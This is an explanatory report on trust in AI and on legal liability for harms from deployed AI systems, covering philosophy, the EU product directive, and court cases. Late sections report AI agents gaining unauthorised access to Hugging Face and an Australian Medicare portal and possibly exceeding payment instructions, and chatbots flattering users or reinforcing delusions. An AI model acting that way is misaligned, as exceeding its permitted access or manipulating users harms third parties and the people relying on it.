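*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but can't properly trust it. Someone who trusts another person to do something is confident that they will do it, thinks them competent, and stands to lose if they don't. All of this can apply to AI. But Ryan adds that someone who trusts another person also expects them to act out of goodwill or a sense of duty, and may feel betrayed, not merely disappointed, if that trust is broken. AI has no feelings that could move it to help someone who is counting on it, and nobody can sensibly hold it responsible.

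Some philosophers define trust as a rational prediction that someone will do as expected, and AI fits that definition. Ryan argues that this definition describes only reliance, using an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal penalties. They can predict his behavior and rely on him while the penalties last, but that doesn't make him trustworthy.

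Ryan was writing about narrow AI, which does a limited range of tasks. Today's assistants are much more general, but the argument still applies to them if they have no feelings and can't be held responsible. Ryan would replace the term "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", and ask whether the organisations that build and use AI are trustworthy.

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, point out that "reliable" suggests regular, predictable behaviour, which complex AI systems often lack. They think this uncertainty makes it reasonable to speak of trust. But uncertainty can't be enough, because a sailor is uncertain about the wind and doesn't trust it the way people trust a friend.

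### Obligations that come from a function

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. An object that wants nothing can still have obligations in a thin sense, because it has a function. For example, a heart should pump blood and a knife should cut.

An artefact's design function is what its maker intended it to do. It may also have an "etiological" function, which is what earlier things of its kind did that led people to keep making them. Suppose a developer designs a cancer detector that can't recognise even the simplest tumours. It works as designed, but people keep making cancer detectors because they find tumours, so it fails an obligation that comes with being a cancer detector. Simion and Kelp give the etiological function priority when the two functions conflict.

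This is useful for certification because a developer couldn't make a poor cancer detector trustworthy just by leaving simple tumours out of its stated purpose. However, a completely new kind of product has no history of success, so its designer's intentions would be the only basis for judging it.

The account also explains why criteria should differ between products. Simion and Kelp think a credit-scoring system should be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their chances. A diagnostic system may not need to explain its workings to patients, who often couldn't understand them.

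Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, raises a dilemma about which of an AI system's functions count toward its trustworthiness. A cancer detector's function is to represent the world accurately, while other systems have practical functions, such as writing useful programs (Google DeepMind's AlphaCode) or keeping people watching (YouTube's recommender). If only accuracy counts, AlphaCode can't qualify as trustworthy, however good its code. If practical functions count too, the recommender is fully trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching, even if it does so by recommending conspiracy theories.

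In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) accept that practical functions count. They say the recommender can be trustworthy at keeping people watching without being trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories, which isn't its function. Similarly, someone can be a trustworthy gang member by promptly carrying out murders. The harm the recommender does is a reason to change it, use it cautiously or stop using it, but on their view it doesn't make the recommender less trustworthy.

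The reply is consistent, but it makes "trustworthy" much less reassuring. A viewer may depend on the recommender to find accurate videos about vaccines, while its function is to hold attention. It could perform that function perfectly and still recommend inaccurate videos. A marker that follows Simion and Kelp therefore has to state the system's task, and users have to check that it is the task they need done.

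Another critic, Fei Song, objects that the account implies AI can betray people. Kelp and Simion aren't sure this is absurd. They borrow the philosopher Katherine Hawley's example of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You can predict the sandwiches, but you have no right to expect them, so you can't feel betrayed if they stop coming. By contrast, people are entitled to expect a cancer detector to find tumours. That seems right, but a patient whose tumour it missed would want an explanation from the hospital or the developer, which suggests that the entitlement is a claim on them rather than on the detector.

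### Trust in the organisation

*What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (Purves, Sturm and Madock, 2024) looks for a middle way between the view that only full moral agents can be trustworthy and the view that trustworthiness is just reliability. It treats an AI system as part of an institution and considers only systems that help decide whether someone qualifies for good or bad treatment, such as getting a loan. On this account, such a system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts, and publicly provides evidence of both.

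Suppose a bank's software predicts defaults accurately but rejects a woman who missed payments while she was in intensive care. The software may have no way to take her illness into account, but the bank's lending process can if a loan officer is able to consider it and overturn the decision. An assessor would therefore have to examine the staff and the appeals procedure as well as the model.

Public evidence is an odd requirement in a definition of trustworthiness, because someone can be trustworthy without anyone knowing it. Kelp and Simion imagine a joker who plants false evidence against an honest person. Given that evidence, nobody should trust the victim, but the victim is still trustworthy. Providing public evidence makes more sense as a duty of organisations that have power over people who can't inspect their work.

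Manzini and colleagues, who all worked for Google, distinguish between trust in an AI assistant and trust in its developer. Users need each to be competent and aligned with their interests. The table gives an example of each kind of failure.

| | Failure of competence | Failure of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It manages a user's savings without the skill to do so | It learned medicine from a forum of non-experts, and gives convincing but unsafe advice |
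| Developer | It builds a medical assistant without consulting doctors | It makes a holiday assistant favour hotels that have paid |

On this account, an assistant can be trustworthy only if its developer has the right motives as well as the right skills. That seems slightly too strong, because a company that cared only about profit might build an excellent assistant to keep its customers. But like the sexist employer, it would behave well only while the incentive lasted, so its motives still matter to whether next year's version will be as good.

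Manzini and colleagues want evidence from the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside governance. They describe such documentation as a signal of trustworthiness, not full proof. They also admit that dividing trust between two parties is a simplification, because one company may build a model and another may turn it into a product. A bank that deploys another company's model would need its own row in the table.

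*(E)-Trust and Its Function* gives a different reason not to place trust in the software itself. It argues that trust helps people cope with being vulnerable to others, but only if the trusted party can respond to being trusted. A doctor, for example, may take more care on learning that a patient is frightened and depends on their advice. According to the article, narrow AI can't respond in this way, so people should direct their trust to those who can respond and whom they can hold responsible.

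### The objection to the label

In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", according to *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023). Metzinger belonged to the European expert group whose seven principles appeared on labels in several of the experiments. The argument is that only something with suitable motives or moral obligations can be trustworthy, and AI has neither. Calling AI untrustworthy would then be just as mistaken, because the concept of trustworthiness wouldn't apply to it.

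Zanotti and colleagues defend the phrase "trustworthy AI". They think trust in AI and trust between people are distinct but related, and that the phrase can usefully refer to the ethical choices involved in designing and using a system. In *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) add that the objection to the phrase depends on assuming both that "trustworthy" is meant literally and that trust in AI must follow the pattern of trust between people. Rejecting either assumption is enough to answer the objection.

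Even if the phrase makes sense, it could mislead the public. Some philosophers argue that most people will see a label such as "Trustworthy AI" or "Responsible AI" without reading the policy behind it. When a system fails, they may blame the software and overlook the company. They may also suffer the needless hurt of feeling betrayed by a machine. Companies might find it easier to win trust by making a product more human-like than by making it better. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) similarly warns that people may assign responsibility to things that can't bear it, which would weaken accountability.

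These critics would rather describe systems as reliable, safe, explainable or sustainable, and ask whether companies are "trustworthy about AI". They admit their worry is speculative, because they knew of no study of how the labels affect the public. But they think changing the wording takes so little effort that even a speculative risk justifies it.

De Almeida and colleagues' study gives the worry some support, because its certification label raised even affective trust in a hiring program. But they didn't compare "trustworthy" with another word, so a "reliable AI" label might have had the same effect. Researchers could easily test this directly by telling one group about a harmful mistake by a "certified trustworthy" system and another group about the same mistake by a "certified reliable" system, then asking each group who was to blame.

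The replacement words can also mislead people. Someone can call a system "reliable" without specifying what it is reliable at. YouTube's recommender, for example, may be very reliable at keeping people watching.

In a 2025 article, Zanotti accepts the word "trustworthy" for AI systems but rejects trust as a goal. According to the abstract in OwnYourAI's *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted*, trust depends on many things unrelated to a system's quality, some common ways of building trust are ethically questionable, and trust can lead people to stop monitoring systems whose risks are largely unknown. The last point is especially strong if trust means relying on a system without checking it further, as some philosophers define it.

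On this view, a certifier shouldn't count more people trusting a product after seeing its seal as a success. But too little trust is also a problem, as it was with the doctors who rejected correct advice from AI.

### The responsibility gap

People normally blame someone for a harm only if that person had some control over it and could have foreseen it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create harms for which nobody meets these conditions. With an ordinary machine, the maker is responsible for a bad design and the operator for misuse. But a machine that learns can act in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias wrote that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in Ryan). The machine can't take responsibility either, so the victim has nobody to hold responsible.

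Ryan denies that makers escape responsibility in this way. Companies choose to release their products and have always had a duty to make sure they are safe. Ryan thinks it would be absurd for a carmaker to disclaim responsibility for a crash because the car had made its own decision. Some people fear that holding companies responsible would slow progress. Ryan replies that if it makes companies take more care over safety, they should be doing so anyway.

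Matthias's argument is also weaker when people can predict roughly how many errors a system will make. Suppose software misses 2% of fractures and a group of hospitals uses it on 10,000 fractures a year. Nobody can say which fractures it will miss, but the developer and the hospitals know that it will miss about 200. They can decide whether to use the software and whether a radiologist rechecks the scans. If they skipped an inexpensive second check that would have caught half the errors, patients could reasonably blame them.

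Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI system makes an error that nobody could have foreseen, despite careful testing. One reply is that this leaves no gap in responsibility, because nobody did anything wrong and the harm was bad luck. That may not satisfy a patient whose obvious fracture the software missed. A radiologist who made the same mistake would owe the patient an apology, and it seems unfair that the patient should get nothing because software made it instead.

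A company can fill this gap by agreeing in advance to answer for what its system does. It can explain the error, apologise, correct the system and help the victim, even if it isn't guilty of anything. Dog owners do something similar when they replace a neighbour's shoes that their dog chewed. Ryan notes that makers of self-driving cars have begun to acknowledge responsibility. Whether the law requires them to pay compensation is a separate question.

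Other philosophers think that some AI systems could eventually bear responsibility. Christian List argued in 2021 that if a corporation can be an agent, an AI system could be one too, but that existing systems didn't meet all the conditions for moral agency. For now, the comparison is more useful for thinking about the responsibility of companies. If a corporation is an agent, people can blame the company as a whole for a faulty product, even if hundreds of employees each contributed a little and none did enough to deserve much blame.

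### The moral crumple zone

When something goes wrong with an automated system, people sometimes blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person closest to the system takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it.

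One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A valve stuck open, but an indicator light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators made mistakes, but blaming "operator error" diverts attention from the misleading cue that the control room's designers had given them.

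Lewis, Marsh and Pitt see a similar pattern in the marketing of AI. They criticise companies that promote an AI system as trustworthy, then say they can't control it once they have sold it. For example, a company might advertise a self-driving car and then blame an inattentive driver for a crash.

An organisation can create a moral crumple zone while trying to close a responsibility gap. Suppose a hospital requires a radiologist to approve every result from its fracture software, and sends the radiologist 300 scans an hour, which leaves 12 seconds for each. The radiologist signs every result but can't do much to prevent errors. If a certificate requires human oversight, the assessor should check whether the overseer has the time, information and authority to reject the software's answers.

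### What the marker should say, and whom it should name

The positions lead to different markers for the same product. The table applies them to the bank's loan software.

| Position | Possible wording | Whom or what it should name |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan | "Reliable at predicting defaults" | The software, plus the developer and bank that are responsible for it |
| Simion and Kelp | "Trustworthy at predicting defaults" | The software and its task |
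| Purves and colleagues | "Trustworthy lending decisions", with public evidence | The bank's lending process |
| Manzini and colleagues | Separate findings on competence and alignment | The software and its developer |
| Critics of the label | "Responsible in its use of AI" | The bank or the developer, but not the software |

A certifier could meet most of these demands without settling the argument about the word "trustworthy". For example, a marker could read: "The bank uses version 3 of this software to predict whether applicants will repay personal loans. In an outside test on 5,000 past loans, it was right 92% of the time. The bank is responsible for every decision, and its lending office can overturn any of them." The marker should also name the developer and the assessor, and list what each has agreed to answer for. The developer can correct the model, for instance, and the assessor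 can withdraw the certificate.

Matthias's problem is a reason to name a responsible person before anything goes wrong, and Elish's is a reason to choose someone with real control. The loan officer who passes on the software's decisions would be a poor choice unless the bank lets the officer change them.

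## Who is legally liable for harm by a deployed AI system?

A company can volunteer to answer for what its AI system does, as the bank in the sample marker does. Under legal liability, a court can order a company to compensate someone it has harmed, whether or not the company agrees. Someone harmed by an AI system may struggle to work out which company to sue, since several may have helped to build and run it.

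### From developer to user

Suppose one company trains a general image-recognition model, and a second company uses that model in its fracture-detection software. A hospital buys the software, and a radiologist uses it.

| | Controls | Knows | Often doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training and new versions | How the model did in its own tests | What other companies build with it |
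| Product maker | The software's purpose, testing and instructions | How often it misses fractures in tests | What data the model learned from |
| Deployer (the hospital) | Which scans the software checks, and how much time staff have | Its own patients and equipment | Why the software makes mistakes |
| User (the radiologist) | Whether to accept a result | The patient's scan and history | The error rate for patients like this one |

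The patient has no control over how the AI software is built, tested or used, and may not even know that the hospital uses it. If the software misses a child's broken wrist, the model may have a weakness, the product maker may have tested it only on adults' scans, or the hospital may have ignored an instruction not to use it on children. Each organisation can blame another, and the patient usually doesn't have the records that would show who was at fault.

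The chain is shorter for someone who uses ChatGPT directly, because OpenAI develops the model, makes the product and runs it.

### Fault and strict liability

Under fault liability, the injured person must prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, also called no-fault liability, the maker of a defective product must pay even if it took reasonable care.

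Suppose an update to the fracture software garbles scans from one rare make of X-ray machine. The product maker tested the update thoroughly, but not on that machine. A patient might lose a fault claim, because the testing was reasonable, and still win a strict liability claim, because the software was defective.

Strict liability doesn't make a company pay for every error. Software that misses 2% of fractures isn't necessarily defective, since nobody expects it to be perfect. A patient could easily lose a lawsuit over a missed hairline fracture that most radiologists would also miss, but would have a much better case if the software missed an obvious break.

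The main argument for strict liability is that a maker can spread the cost of accidents. If defects cause $200,000 of harm a year and hospitals run 100,000 scans, adding $2 to the price of each scan would cover it, while a single uncompensated patient might lose a year's wages. The main argument against it is that a maker pays for the injuries its product causes but doesn't collect the full value of preventing others. It might therefore hold back software that would do more good than harm.

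### The EU's new product rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends strict liability to software, including AI systems. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

Liability does not depend on whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, or on whether the customer pays for it. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

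An injured person can sue the product's manufacturer, and also the model's developer if a defect in the model made the product defective. Each can be liable for the full amount, and they can then dispute how to split it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU are also liable, which could help people injured by American or Chinese systems.

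A deployer also counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on someone else's AI system, or if it substantially modifies a system outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the first point about businesses that sell agents under their own brand. A hospital that only uses the fracture software doesn't count as a manufacturer, but one that develops its own software might.

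The directive covers only some kinds of harm, and only harm to individuals. The table assumes that a defect in an AI system caused each loss.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury gets worse because software missed it | Yes, including lost wages |
| A chatbot causes a psychological illness that doctors recognise | Yes |
| An agent deletes a family's only copies of its photos | Yes |
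| An agent deletes a company's customer records | No |
| An agent sends $3,600 to the wrong account | No |
| A bank's software rejects a loan because of the applicant's sex | No |

The directive excludes discrimination and purely financial loss, though both can be serious. Victims can still sue under other laws, but they may have to prove fault.

A second limit, which could matter a great deal for chatbots, is that the directive treats software as a product but does not treat information, such as the content of an e-book, as one. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was not part of the paper's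 physical qualities.

If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer could argue that the answer was only information. The reader could reply that the software malfunctioned, because its purpose is to produce sound answers. The reader seems to have the better argument, since the directive names AI systems as products and covers damage that software causes when it runs. But courts haven't yet settled the question.

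### What the injured person has to prove

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider how the company presented the product, so promises of reliability could count against it. They also have to consider foreseeable misuse, such as mistakes users make when they aren't concentrating. A warning doesn't make up for a defect, so a developer probably can't avoid liability just by displaying "AI can make mistakes" under every answer.

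The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claim looks plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The EU's delay to the AI Act weakens the second presumption for now, because a company can't break the Act's high-risk requirements before they apply. They will apply to the fracture software from August 2028, but laws on medical devices already do.

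Another presumption is meant for complex products. Suppose a patient can show that the fracture software was probably defective, but can't prove it without explaining how the model works. The patient would lose in a national court that normally demands near certainty. But under the directive, the court must presume the defect if proving it would be excessively difficult and the patient shows that it is likely. The company can still offer evidence to rebut the presumption.

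A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. AI systems often fail in ways that nobody predicted, but this defence may not cover those failures. In the directive's introductory notes, the European Parliament and Council explain that a manufacturer should stay liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. A court might therefore reject the defence if the developer knew what kinds of errors to expect, even if it couldn't predict the particular one. That would close much of the responsibility gap, at least for compensation. Member states can also remove the defence for particular types of product.

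A maker of ordinary goods isn't usually liable for defects that arise after it sells them. Software makers can't use this defence while they control the product, for example by supplying updates. They can be liable for a bad update and for failing to supply one that safety requires, but not if they supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. If an update or the system's own learning changes the product substantially, the law treats it as a new product. A chatbot launched in 2023 could therefore come under the new rules once its developer makes a substantial change.

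Companies can't use their terms and conditions to exclude or limit this liability towards an injured person. The injured person normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

### Will national laws be ready?

EU directives generally take effect through national laws, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. In early December it was unclear how many would be on time. Governments often miss such deadlines. In September the European Commission began proceedings against 18 countries for missing the deadline on one set of electricity rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

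If a state misses the deadline for putting a directive into national law, injured people could lose out, because they generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts have to interpret existing law in line with the directive where possible, but they can't rewrite that law. In some cases, injured people may be able to claim compensation from the state.

### When a chatbot costs someone money

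People who lose only money usually have to rely on contract law or prove fault. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how such a claim can succeed against a deployer. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days after their ticket was issued. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount, but the airline refused because its actual policy didn't allow claims after travel.

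Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

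The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is sensible. An airline can check its chatbot's answers against its own policies far more easily than a customer can. The customer also didn't have to find out who had built the chatbot. If the airline had bought the chatbot from a supplier, it could have tried to recover the money under their contract.

The facts were unusually simple, though, because Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation and anyone could compare the answer with the airline's policy. If an AI system rejects someone's loan application, that person might have no idea whether the bank was careless.

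### The law that the EU dropped

In 2022, the Commission had proposed a second law for such cases, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped people bring fault claims by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's carelessness caused the system's harmful output, but the claimant would still have had to establish fault.

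The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament debated whether to replace it. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that people hold its manufacturer liable. Van Sparrentak wants a new law that also covers AI systems during development and testing.

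On the other side, the centre-right Swedish MEP Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, some of which don't apply yet. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also repeatedly called the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). The disagreement doesn't entirely follow party lines. Axel Voss, from the same centre-right group as Kokalari, has criticised how the Commission enforces the Act and is among the MEPs who have pointed to gaps in the law.

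The new product directive would already cover an AI system that injured someone at home, so the phone charger example isn't the best argument for a new law. But the directive doesn't cover most harm to businesses. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face couldn't claim under the directive because it isn't an individual. A developer can also defend itself by proving that it hadn't yet put the system on the market or into service, which could exclude a lot of harm during testing.

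Kokalari's argument also has a gap, because the AI Act allows authorities to fine companies, which may prevent harm, but doesn't give victims a right to compensation. A better reason to wait is that courts haven't yet applied the new product rules, and national fault laws already cover some of the remaining cases. The argument for reviving the law therefore depends mostly on how often people lose those cases because they can't get the evidence.

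### Is a chatbot a product?

American courts have faced much the same question as the one about the horseradish. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an AI companion app, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The defendants argued that the chatbot's words were constitutionally protected speech and that the app wasn't a product.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. The judge also allowed a claim against Google, which the mother accused of supplying components of the system. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling didn't establish that the app was defective or caused the death.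 The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case never reached trial.

The distinction between design and ideas may be hard to apply. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. But when a chatbot encourages a user's delusion, its words could count as ideas even though they result from training and settings that the company chose. If courts treated all such words as ideas, product liability would not cover many of the worst failures. Treating them all as design could make companies liable for unpopular opinions.

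### The states' cases against OpenAI

State governments can avoid this problem by suing over what a company told its customers. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. They filed separate but coordinated cases, and large parts of the complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

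Eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't. They argue that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The alleged harms include reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violent attacks. Florida had brought a similar case in June, British Columbia sued in September, and OpenAI faces dozens of private suits.

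OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It conceded that no system can be perfect and said it would work with states on policies for the whole industry.

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues support part of the states' argument, since flattering chatbots won more trust even when they gave bad advice. But they don't show that OpenAI knew this when it described ChatGPT as safe, or that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The courts will have to examine OpenAI's statements and records.

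Even if the states win, the injured families may get little compensation, because consumer protection cases often end in penalties paid to the state and orders to change a product. The families may still need to file their own lawsuits, in which they would have to prove what caused the harm.

### Agents that act for a customer

An AI agent can cause a loss directly by making a purchase or a payment. No US federal law fully settles how the developer, the deployer and the user should share these losses, according to the Chinese news report *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (凤凰网, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI companies shouldn't get immunity, and that making developers liable was the best way to ensure safety.

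Banks are settling part of the question themselves. On 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced that the bank was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts. "You don't want rogue agents," he told investors (Hong, 2026). He also warned that customers who let an outside agent into their account would have to take responsibility for that decision, according to 凤凰网.

Wells Fargo added a similar rule to its terms from 24 November. The bank treats an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you" and warns customers that they use agents "AT YOUR OWN RISK" (Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). Citibank's new terms go further and hold customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent (송, 2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*).

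The banks have a reasonable case, because if a customer tells an agent to pay a $400 bill and it pays $4,000, the bank sees only a payment made with the correct password. It didn't choose the agent and doesn't know what the customer asked for. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an Axios report that some agents may already have exceeded their instructions at JPMorgan, though Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report.

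But the banks also have a commercial interest in discouraging outside agents. Colliander (2026) points out in *Bankerna* that several large American banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

Courts may not always enforce the terms. US law limits what consumers can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, and a bank can't remove that protection by contract. There is an exception: customers who give someone else their login details are normally liable for that person's transfers, even those that exceed their instructions, until they tell the bank to stop accepting them. Regulators had family members and colleagues in mind when they wrote it, so courts may have to decide whether the exception covers an AI agent. A transfer by a criminal who hacks the agent looks more like ordinary theft, so Citibank's rule on hacking seems easier to challenge.

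A bank's terms also don't stop the customer from suing the agent's developer, though the developer's terms may limit what the customer can recover. In the EU, the Product Liability Directive wouldn't cover the $3,600 overpayment because the loss is purely financial.

Leaving these losses with customers can also mean that nobody fixes the problem. Suppose an agent has a million customers and makes one wrong payment a year for every 1,000 of them, at an average cost of $500. The losses total $500,000 a year, and the developer could halve them by spending $100,000. Each customer expects to lose only 50 cents a year, so few would switch to a safer agent. A developer that had to pay for the errors would spend the $100,000 to save $250,000. But customers who knew the developer would pay might give the agent more access than it needed.

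Limiting what agents can do may prevent more losses than arguing over who pays for those losses. The German bank Scalable Capital lets customers use ChatGPT and other assistants to place trades, but the customer has to approve each one, and the assistants can't withdraw money. Meta is developing a standard way for agents to identify themselves to companies. If that standard also recorded what the customer had authorised, courts could more easily tell an agent's error from a customer's change of mind.

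Agents can also harm people who never agreed to any terms. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of this until September, according to the magazine Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

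OpenAI couldn't use a customer agreement to pass on the loss in a case like this. A claim would probably depend on whether it had taken reasonable care to limit and monitor the agent's access. The argument that the agent acted on its own would probably fail, as Air Canada's did. But a government that suffered little damage would recover little by suing, so fines and duties to report incidents may do more than lawsuits to make developers careful.

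### When the company can't pay

A plaintiff who wins a case gains little if the company has no money to pay. Futurism reported that Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after facing lawsuits over the deaths of young users. In December the company announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval.

In a bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on the company's assets usually get paid before people who sued for injuries. Suppose a company's assets sell for $32 million, $12 million goes to those lenders and to legal costs, and injured people and other creditors are owed $100 million. The remaining $20 million would pay them 20 cents on the dollar. The buyer can often acquire the product without taking on the old claims, so the chatbot may keep running even though the people it harmed remain mostly unpaid.

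The EU's rules provide some protection against this, because an injured person can claim the full amount from any liable company. If the developer of the image model went bankrupt, the patient could still sue the maker of the fracture software. The directive also allows, but doesn't require, member states to set up funds for people who can't recover compensation from anyone, preferably without using public money.

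Insurance could help more people get compensated for harm, since an insurer may be able to pay after the liable company has failed. Insurers could also encourage safety by charging careful companies less or refusing to cover companies that won't allow an audit. But an insurer would need evidence that certified systems cause fewer losses before charging less for them.

AI is harder to insure than most products because many customers may depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $2 million claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, costing $20 million, and will hardly ever get more than 20, costing $40 million. But if all the companies use the same model, and one fault would affect them all, there is a 1% chance of 1,000 claims in the same year, costing $2 billion. The average yearly cost is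 the same, but the insurer needs about 50 times as much money available to survive a bad year.

Insurers can cap payouts for AI-related harm at a low amount or exclude AI altogether. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A deployer that assumes its ordinary business insurance covers its chatbot might therefore find out only after an accident that it doesn't.

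Governments could make insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers, so that victims wouldn't have to depend on a company choosing to buy it. That seems most practical for uses where the possible losses are limited and fairly predictable, such as an agent that can spend at most $500 a day. For a model that could cause billions of dollars in losses at once, private insurers might not offer enough cover, and a government would have to provide some of it or accept that some victims would go unpaid.

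## Who is to blame when the user relied too much or the certificate was wrong?

A company whose AI system causes harm may argue that the user should have checked the answer, or that an independent assessor had certified the system. Courts have often dealt with unchecked answers, mostly when lawyers cited cases that don't exist. They have rarely considered AI certificates, but for about a decade they heard cases about certificates issued to a breast-implant manufacturer.

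### Lawyers who cited invented cases

The first prominent American case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which an AI-generated brief cited seven cases that didn't exist. By December 2025, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin held about 712 decisions on invented content in court cases around the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026, the total was 2,184, according to the company Vaquill AI. Some of the increase may come from judges and opposing lawyers looking harder for invented content. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves.

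The penalties vary widely. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a US appeals court found 16 invented quotations and five other serious errors in one brief, and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. A federal judge in Oregon dismissed a family's lawsuit over a winery after a visiting lawyer filed more than 20 fake citations and quotations. The judge fined that lawyer $15,500 and ordered a local lawyer who had barely taken part to pay 15% of $94,704 in costs and fees, according to *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (Mealey's, 2026). Another appeals court made two lawyers pay their opponents' fees of $26,315 and also fined them, though accounts of the amount differ. Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit sanctions attorneys for fake citations* gives $15,000 each, while Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions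 for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* gives $45,000 each.

Some lawyers have also lost the right to practise for a time. In June 2026 a third appeals court suspended Mike Singh Sethi for six months for submitting invented material and making false statements about using AI. The immigration appeals board then barred Sethi from its courts for the same period (Mullane, 2026, *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*). A Canadian tribunal suspended a lawyer who had lied about using ChatGPT, in what may be the first suspension there due partly to AI use (Mach, 2026, *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license after finding she lied*). In Britain, a tribunal banned a foreign lawyer who had repeatedly failed to check AI-assisted submissions (Dino, 2026, *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*).

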